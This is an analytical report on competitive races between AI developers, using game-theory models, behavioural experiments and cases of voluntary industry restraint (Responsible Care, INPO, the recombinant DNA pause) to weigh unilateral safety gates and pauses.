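Many companies can expand a little at a time, and each addition to capacity lowers the price for everyone. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modelled this kind of competition and found that it "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait, so that firms invest when they expect to do little better than break even. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, restates the result for two firms and notes that it extends to more. A firm invests when the price reaches the perfectly competitive threshold divided by (1 − s/ε). Here s is the firm's market share and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If n equal firms share the market, s is 1/n, and new capacity is worth more than its cost by this proportion:

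premium = 1/(nε − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.5 and the same interest rate, growth and volatility as before, the premium shrinks quickly:

| Number of firms | Premium over cost | Yearly revenue per $100 of new capacity when firms build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | $24.00 |
| 2 | 50% | $12.00 |
| 3 | 29% | $10.29 |
| 5 | 15% | $9.23 |
| 10 | 7% | $8.57 |
| No limit | 0% | $8.00 |

Most of the fall comes with the second and third firms, but firms wait even with unlimited competition. At 4% interest, revenue of $4 a year would cover the cost of $100 of capacity if that revenue were certain to last, yet no firm builds until revenue reaches $8. Rivals keep revenue from rising above $8 by building more, while weak demand can push it down, so a firm that builds at $8 only breaks even on average.

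In Grenadier's model, firms commit at the start to investment plans that respond to demand but ignore what rivals do. In *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, Back and Paulsen (2009) showed that his result fails if firms can react to each other, because any of them could invest sooner and take the others' opportunities. They found an equilibrium in which waiting has no value, no matter how few firms there are.

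Later work found less bleak outcomes. In *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg 2024), two firms base their decisions on how much capacity each already has. If the larger firm builds more than expected, it lowers the price at which both will build in future, which hurts its own market. Waiting then keeps some of its value, and neither firm has to threaten a drastic punishment. Novy-Marx describes an equilibrium in which two firms do as well as a shared monopoly, but each must see and answer any deviation immediately. Restraint can therefore survive between rivals that watch each other closely, though the same models also allow it to fail.

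Property developers seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Bulan and colleagues studied 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. A one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of returns reduced the probability of building by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in prices. For the 5% of units with the most potential competitors nearby, the volatility specific to the local market had virtually no effect on timing. This is good evidence that competition weakens the incentive to wait, since ordinary caution about risk would not disappear with more competitors nearby. It is weaker evidence of how much earlier developers would enter a race for a single large prize, because neighbouring condominium projects can all find buyers.

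### Reasons to let someone else go first

In the worked example, the leader's experience doesn't help its rival. In practice, the second firm can often copy what worked and avoid the leader's accidents. Dai and colleagues give the example of Zantac, an ulcer drug that succeeded as a late entrant, and model the benefit as a lower entry cost for the follower. If the follower pays no more than half what the leader pays, both firms want to be second. If the leader pays 100 and the follower pays 50, neither firm enters until Y reaches 16, twice the lone firm's trigger. Even at 16, each firm enters at a rate of only about 8% a year, because it hopes the other will go first.

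Smaller savings only slow the race. If the follower pays 80 in the worked example, the first entry comes at 6.4, later than 5.33 but still earlier than 8. Following is always better than leading only if the saving exceeds a quarter of the cost. In an example from Dai and colleagues with a small saving, the firms race when profits are moderate and hold back when profits are higher. How much a follower learns from an accident also depends on whether the leader reports it.

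The gain from moving first may also be small. Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms can then wait and adopt the technology together at a late date that suits them best. To see part of the reason, suppose that in the worked example a firm alone in the market earned only 0.6Y, because customers were slow to adopt the product, while two firms still earned Y/2 each. A lone firm would enter at time 13.3, and the race would bring entry forward only to 11.4.

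A firm that is far enough ahead can also wait. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up if they cannot leapfrog the leader. A cost advantage can have a similar effect. If one firm in the worked example could enter for 100 and its rival's cost were 131 or more, the lower-cost firm could safely wait until time 8, because its rival would not want to lead any earlier.

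But that firm would need to know its rival's costs. When those costs are hidden, the best trigger can lie anywhere between the break-even point and the monopolist's trigger, depending on how much the firm fears preemption, according to *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*. A firm might therefore invest early to preempt a rival that was not close to investing.

### What this implies for a self-imposed gate

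In the two-firm example, a firm that could bind itself not to enter before Y reached 8 would lose nothing on average. Its rival would no longer fear being beaten, and would do best to wait until about 8 too. The bound firm would give up the lead, but in the race leading was worth no more than following. This result could easily fail for AI developers. If a third developer could do the same work, the two without a gate would still race each other. Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalisation does not generally hold with more than two firms, so the bound developer might lose a great deal. The others would also have to believe the promise, which is hard when the developer can rewrite its policy. And the leading AI companies overtake each other too often for any of them to rely on a head start.

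### The harm that firms leave out

These models count only what the firms gain and lose. Suppose that entering the market also does $50 million of expected harm to other people, which the firm never has to pay for. The full cost is then $150 million, and by the same rule nobody should enter until Y reaches 12. The lone firm enters at 8 and racing firms enter at 5.33, so ending the race would close less than half of the gap between 5.33 and 12. Customers may also gain more than they pay, which is a reason to enter sooner. If those extra benefits were worth half as much as the profits, the best entry point for society would fall from 12 to 8, where the lone firm already enters. The lone firm enters too early if the harm it ignores, as a share of its cost, is larger than the benefits it ignores, as a share of its profits.

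The harm also changes how to judge a delay. Dai and colleagues calculate that firms waiting for each other to go first can destroy almost 40% of an industry's potential value, but they count only the two firms' value. If the product is dangerous, the public may be better off with the delay. But when a follower learns from a leader's accident, that accident may have harmed people outside both firms.

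The firms in these models also cannot make entry safer, because they choose only when to enter. In a separate family of games, firms choose how much to invest in safety.

In the standard model, a firm also improves its estimate of V just by watching the market. Murto points to uncertainty that passive waiting does not resolve, and much of the uncertainty about a new technology's dangers is probably of this kind. A company that stops work for six months and runs no tests may know little more afterward than before. The option value of a hold therefore depends on what the company or others do to investigate the danger during it.

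## Models and experiments on safety in a race

A developer that fears a rival can keep a safety gate but save time by doing less to pass it, with fewer tests or weaker safeguards. Several models of AI races include this choice, unlike the investment models, and researchers have also paid people to play such races.

### How much safety a race leaves

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described perhaps the simplest model of such a race. Several teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

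A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, all n teams pick the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth e × safety more than losing, so the team gains ε × e × safety/µ. But it also causes a disaster in some of the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

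safety = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it takes just enough risk to discourage the second team from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (e), so a leader with a small lead over a hated rival has a very low safety level.

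The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1, which means that a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
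| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. When µ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) is 4 and e (enmity) is 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

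A different model supports the result about the number of teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

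Under a unilateral gate, one team would publicly commit to complete safety before the others choose their safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but their model can be solved for it. With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capabilities, the unbound team raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.82 because it no longer needs to take as much risk to win. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the probability of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The bound team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

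With five teams, almost all of this benefit disappears. The four unbound teams still compete with each other, so they raise their safety only from 0.20 to 0.25. One of them almost always wins, and the probability of disaster falls from 80% to 75%. As in the investment models, a unilateral gate helps far more when the bound team has one rival than when it has several.

### When a rule against unsafe work helps

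Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation improves a race and when it hinders it. They simulated a population of 100 players that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some players always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players move v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything they have earned.

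If the prize is close and large, only the prize matters. Unsafe players reach it v times as fast as safe players but lose it to a setback with probability p, so when p is above 1 − 1/v, players do better on average if everyone works safely. But safe behaviour spreads only at a higher level of risk. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player that avoids a setback gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, v times as fast. Working safely is therefore the better strategy only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

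If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is above 78%, players avoid unsafe work without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by working safely but race anyway, so regulation helps. Below 33%, a rule that slows everyone down leaves the players worse off.

That last result counts only the players' own earnings. An AI accident may also harm people who have no share in the prize, and counting that harm would justify regulation at lower levels of risk.

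The simulations also show why a small penalty fails. In one set, an inspector caught unsafe players half the time, but unsafe play still took over in the middle range. A caught player lost only that round's earnings, which were tiny compared with the prize, and stayed in the race. A penalty has to put the prize itself at risk, as happens when the FDA keeps a drug off the market.

### Safety research that developers spend on speed

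Much of the case for a hold is that it gives researchers time to make the system safer, but a developer can use better safety methods to build a more powerful system at the same level of risk. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this in 2022, and the research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of the model with Trager.

In Modeling Cooperation's model, each developer chooses from a curve of possible combinations of safety and performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. Higher performance also becomes less risky, so a developer that wants to beat its rivals will move along the curve towards performance. The group compares this with seat belts, which save lives even though some people drive faster when they wear one. Competition makes the effect stronger and can cancel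 the whole safety gain. In rare cases the breakthrough raises total risk, but the group considers the assumptions behind that result too restrictive to apply in practice.

The exception is a developer that already has the highest performance it can reach at a reasonable cost. It cannot use a safety gain to raise performance further, so the gain makes its system safer. Surprisingly, small safety improvements therefore help most with developers that care little about safety, because they have already reached that limit. With more careful developers, only a large safety breakthrough is sure to help.

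It therefore matters whether a gate limits risk or requires a list of safeguards. A developer that has installed every safeguard on a list may then build a more dangerous model, offsetting the added safety, and still pass. If the gate limits the remaining risk, the developer can offset the added safety only as far as the limit allows. AI developers' policies use both kinds of standard, but remaining risk is much harder to measure than whether safeguards are in place.

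### When two firms would choose to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing*, the AI companies' word for deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government forcing them to.

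Each of the two firms in the model picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. While the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits forever. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

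The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and no lasting pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while constant racing breaks down |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival continues. It is higher because the firm no longer advances along with its rival.

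In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1. A leader that slows down alone and then resumes earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. If both firms slowed down from equal positions, each would earn 16% more than in a race. The incentive to race is small here, and a credible sign that the rival would also slow down could overcome it.

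Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Trager and his co-authors are more pessimistic about safety progress because developers in their model can immediately use it to increase performance. In the newer model, each firm must also consider that its rival might respond by racing.

The two models of racing also lead to different conclusions about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But in their model each team chooses once and can't respond later, so it can use information about its rivals only to judge how much risk it must take to win. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model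 and revealing it is short enough. Their model seems closer to how AI developers operate, since developers watch each other's releases and can respond within weeks, but also keep stronger models unreleased.

In the model, the firms slow down only because a disaster would ruin both. An accident that killed many people but left the firms in business would give them much less reason to slow down. The model also has only two firms, and a third that expected to survive a disaster could disrupt the slowdown.

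### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Some made-up numbers show when Anthropic's argument against pausing alone would be right. Suppose the careful developer is ahead, and that its next system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if it continues and 4% if it first pauses to do safety work. A rival's system would carry a 15% risk. Let s be the chance that pausing hands the rival the lead, and assume that only the leader's system matters. The total risk after a pause, in percent, is:

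4(1 − s) + 15s = 4 + 11s

This is less than 10 if s is below 6/11, or about 55%. Pausing could therefore make the world safer even if the careful developer is more likely than not to lose its lead.

The break-even point changes a lot with the inputs, all of them still illustrative:

| Risk without a pause | Risk after a pause | Rival's risk | Pausing lowers total risk if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
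| 10% | 4% | 15% | 55% |
| 10% | 1% | 15% | 64% |
| 10% | 8% | 15% | 29% |
| 10% | 4% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 4% | 12% | 75% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 100% |

A pause is hard to justify if it achieves little or would probably put a reckless rival in the lead. But if the rival is as careful as the developer that pauses, the pause cannot raise total risk, even if the developer is likely to lose its lead. The argument against a unilateral pause therefore holds only if a rival is both close behind and considerably more dangerous. It's not obvious that the companies closest to Anthropic in late 2026 are that much more dangerous.

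Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries competing to build superintelligence and also use 15% for the risk of racing. Nobody knows the true risk, and the surveys of AI researchers they looked at before choosing this number disagree widely. For some values of the other inputs, the model produces the outcome that worries Anthropic, in which the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the weaker one races because it sees its only chance to get ahead.

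The calculation also assumes that the careful developer would certainly have kept the lead without a pause. If the rival had a 30% chance of leading even without a pause, the risk without a pause would be 11.5%. Pausing would then be worthwhile as long as the rival's chance of leading with a pause stayed below 68%.

The biggest assumption is that only one system matters. If both developers finish and each system can independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 23.5% without a pause and 18.4% with one, regardless of which developer finishes first. Losing the lead then does no harm by itself. The pause would increase the total risk only if it led the rival to raise its own risk from 15% to more than 20%.

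### What a lead in months is worth

The chance s depends mainly on how long the pause lasts compared with the time the rival needs to catch up. The developer can only estimate that time. Suppose its estimate is typically wrong by about half (more exactly, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the estimate). With the original risks of 10%, 4% and 15%, this gives:

| Estimated time for the rival to catch up | s for a 3-month pause | Total risk | s for a 6-month pause | Total risk |
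|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | nearly 100% | 15.0% | nearly 100% | 15.0% |
| 3 months | 50% | 9.5% | 98% | 14.7% |
| 6 months | 16% | 5.7% | 50% | 9.5% |
| 12 months | 7% | 4.7% | 16% | 5.7% |

In this example, a pause lowers total risk if it is no longer than the estimated catch-up time, and raises it if it is much longer. A very short pause probably wouldn't cut the developer's own risk from 10% to 4%.

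The time to catch up can be longer than the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates a follower's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader, which he calls diffusion. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch by itself. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. At a constant research speed, the catch-up time divided by the lead is:

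(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

If the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader, u is about 4 and a six-month lead gives roughly 12 months. If it gets nothing from the leader, the same lead gives six months. A follower with the same computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because both have more computing power now than the leader had six months ago.

The leading AI companies are close to that last case, and their leads last only weeks, so s would be nearly 100% if one of them paused for three months. The best open-weight model was six or seven months behind the leading closed developers in cybersecurity, and its developer might need longer than that to catch up if it learns a lot from their work. If no one else is closer, the table suggests that a three-month hold on all the leading closed developers could remove most of the risk that a pause can remove, so coverage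 can matter more than the length of the hold.

Gan also calculates the risk when a leading country pauses while a follower six months behind keeps racing. His numbers are much higher because he adopts a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the leader's full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In a race, the probability of catastrophe from either country is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the probability falls to 29%. For both figures, he assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower goes on to finish its own system, the pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%.

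Whether a lone pause helps a lot or hardly at all depends on what happens after someone wins, which nobody can test in advance. The effect also depends on how the leader uses the pause. If it gives its spare computing power to customers instead of safety research, the probability falls only from 80% to 71%, and it loses the lead.

Some rules make things worse in this model. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, under which the leader slows down just enough to stay below the limit. The ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% when there is no rival, but raises the combined risk from 80% to 97% when the follower races. The ceiling slows the leader near the end, when both countries' systems are most dangerous, so the follower almost catches up. Spreading the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power to make models more capable and 25%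 for safety throughout, the combined risk is 41%.

This is awkward for staged gates, which are usually strictest for the most capable models. A leader that expects to stop late may do better to slow down earlier, while its lead is still useful. But the follower in these calculations never responds to the leader's restraint, and its safety research is only half as productive. The numbers are best read as an illustration, which is how Gan describes them.

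### An AI race with human players

People may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. They analysed data from 338 people. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

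A player who chose Safe in a round earned 1 unit if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and a tie split the prize. But the winner, or each of the tied players, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

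The payoffs give each player a reason to choose Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race where the risk of a setback can reach 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 7 units each.

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a 60% maximum as with a 90% maximum, and their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later.

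In analyses that the researchers had not planned, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe than if the opponent had chosen Safe. Players whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

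The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Because each choice depended on everything that had happened before, the study cannot prove that an opponent's move caused a player's next move.

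Still, the tendency to copy an opponent matters for the lone-pause calculation, which treats the rival's risk as fixed. If one developer's restraint makes its rival somewhat more careful, the rival's risk might fall from 15% to 12%, which would raise the break-even value of s from 55% to 75%. One developer's carelessness could likewise make its rival less careful.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. The models behaved very differently from each other, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some could repeat the rules correctly but failed to track the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. These simulations cost little to run, but they are a poor substitute for evidence about people and a worse one for evidence about companies.

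### Known thresholds and the power to punish

Players in the AI race experiment risked only their own earnings, but those in an earlier climate experiment shared the risk. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, gave students in groups of ten 20 tokens each, which they could keep for money or contribute. If the group contributed at least 150 of its 200 tokens, it avoided a catastrophe that would cost every member a large part of their earnings. The players could announce a target and pledge contributions before they made their real decisions.

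When the players knew that the threshold was 150, most groups avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. But when the players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, cooperation collapsed and almost no group was safe.

A known threshold makes each person's contribution decisive. If the threshold is 150 tokens and nine players have given 135 between them, the group avoids catastrophe only if the tenth gives at least 15. With an uncertain threshold, one more token lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth a lot to the ten players together, but too little to the player who gives the token. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often avoided catastrophe once the uncertainty was small enough.

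AI developers are in something like the uncertain version. They may agree that some level of capability would be catastrophic without better safeguards, but they don't know where that level is, so each can tell itself that one more training run probably won't cross it. A gate at an agreed test result would give them a definite place to stop, even if the real danger began somewhere else, but it would work only if they treated that result as the real threshold.

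Punishment can also keep a group cooperating. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play in groups of four. Each student received 20 units per round and could put some into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge later.

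Contributions fell from round to round when players had no way to punish each other. By the sixth and last round, about three-quarters of them gave five units or less. In another six rounds, players could see what each group member had given and pay one unit to take three from someone else. Contributions rose, and by the last round about three-quarters of the players gave 15 units or more. Most players punished someone at least once, although it cost them money and they would never meet that person again.

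An AI company can criticise a rival or refuse to work with it, but unlike the students, it usually can't take away three dollars of the rival's profit for every dollar it spends. It also can't see inside the rival's laboratory, whereas the students saw every contribution. Angry students could punish strangers at their own expense without asking anybody, while a chief executive would have to explain the decision to a board and to investors. A company that is punished can hire lawyers, lobby the government or move the work somewhere else.

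Companies also differ from these players in ways that could make them more careful. They have safety staff who may object or resign, they can negotiate for months, and they have far more to lose than an hour's pay. We can't learn which of these differences matters most from a laboratory game with small stakes. Players in the AI race experiment also had information that no AI developer has, because the screen displayed both companies' progress and accumulated risk in every round.

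## Voluntary restraint in chemicals, nuclear power and biology

Companies and scientists have sometimes limited their own dangerous work when no law required it, with far more at stake than players in a laboratory game. American chemical companies adopted a common code in 1989, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other after the accident at Three Mile Island, and biologists have twice paused experiments they feared were dangerous. The results ranged from lasting discipline to a chemical industry code that apparently did not reduce pollution.

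### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40% to 58% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

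The codes listed what companies had to do but set no targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. The CMA could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company could also escape the codes by leaving the CMA. Nash, who studied such codes, notes that outsiders still enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying.

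King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. The data began before the programme did. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in each branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

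Companies that emitted more than their size and products would predict were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant in a stricter test of how a company's performance changed when it joined or left. The evidence that membership slowed improvement is therefore weak, but neither test found that members improved faster.

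The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but only companies outside Responsible Care improved faster after 1990 than before. Members continued to improve at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and others towards non-members.

Companies chose whether to join the programme, and those that did may have found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a plant would be in the programme partly from the circumstances of the same company's other plants. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but would not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant.

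The researchers found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7–9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its own by 6% a year. The method assumes that learning to pollute less at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper for a company to do so at another. Their statistical checks supported this assumption, though it seems a strong one.

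The programme appears to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's later paper *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* found that membership improved safety. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, and a company pays for much of the damage from its own accidents, whereas its emissions mostly harm its neighbours. A voluntary code may therefore work where companies have their own reasons to follow it and only need to learn how.

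The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) judged Responsible Care more favourably, citing research that credited its success to executives of leading companies who put pressure on laggards. The pollution data suggest that this pressure was too weak. From 2005, the industry required every member to get certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

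### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

Nuclear operators also shared a reputation, which one of them badly damaged in March 1979 when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

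The Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and described its inspections as of 2011. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of them were INPO's own staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and three or four more on preparation and review. Since 2021, INPO has varied the size of some of these teams to give weaker plants more attention.

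Once a year, INPO's president took the chief executives of all the utilities into a private room and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. Any chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

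Operators also pay less to insure sites with good grades against damage. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual that they own, and it requires any operator that leaves INPO to find equivalent oversight elsewhere. By 2011 no operator had tried this. If one had, the insurer's board would in practice soon have discussed cancelling its cover. At that time the insurer could look at the grades but not keep copies. It now receives the evaluation reports themselves.

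The NRC backed all this with its power to close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC ordered the plant shut in 1987. INPO then assembled a panel of industry executives, which condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs. Pressure from other operators had failed for more than two years but became very effective once the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart.

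In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged its self-regulation a surprising success. King and Lenox cite his explanation of why INPO did better than Responsible Care: it had fewer companies to watch, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO keeps its reports confidential, but if an operator fails to report a breach of federal rules to the NRC, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it.

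INPO's effect on reactor safety is hard to measure. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. All the operators joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Membership did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little scepticism and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

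INPO's standards can also save operators money. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, described a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI developer that stops work at a safety gate rarely recovers its costs through similar savings.

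INPO's complete coverage is now in doubt. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's reactor pilot, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. None of the five companies whose test reactors started up that summer was on the list of participants. Oklo hoped to join within the year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these companies had never built a reactor, so they had not seen INPO's methods save them money. The NRC's chair defended plans for fewer government inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture, but this argument is weaker for new companies that stay outside INPO.

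### Two pauses and a broken norm in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria with dangerous new genes would escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined genes from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody is known to have broken the pause.

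The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

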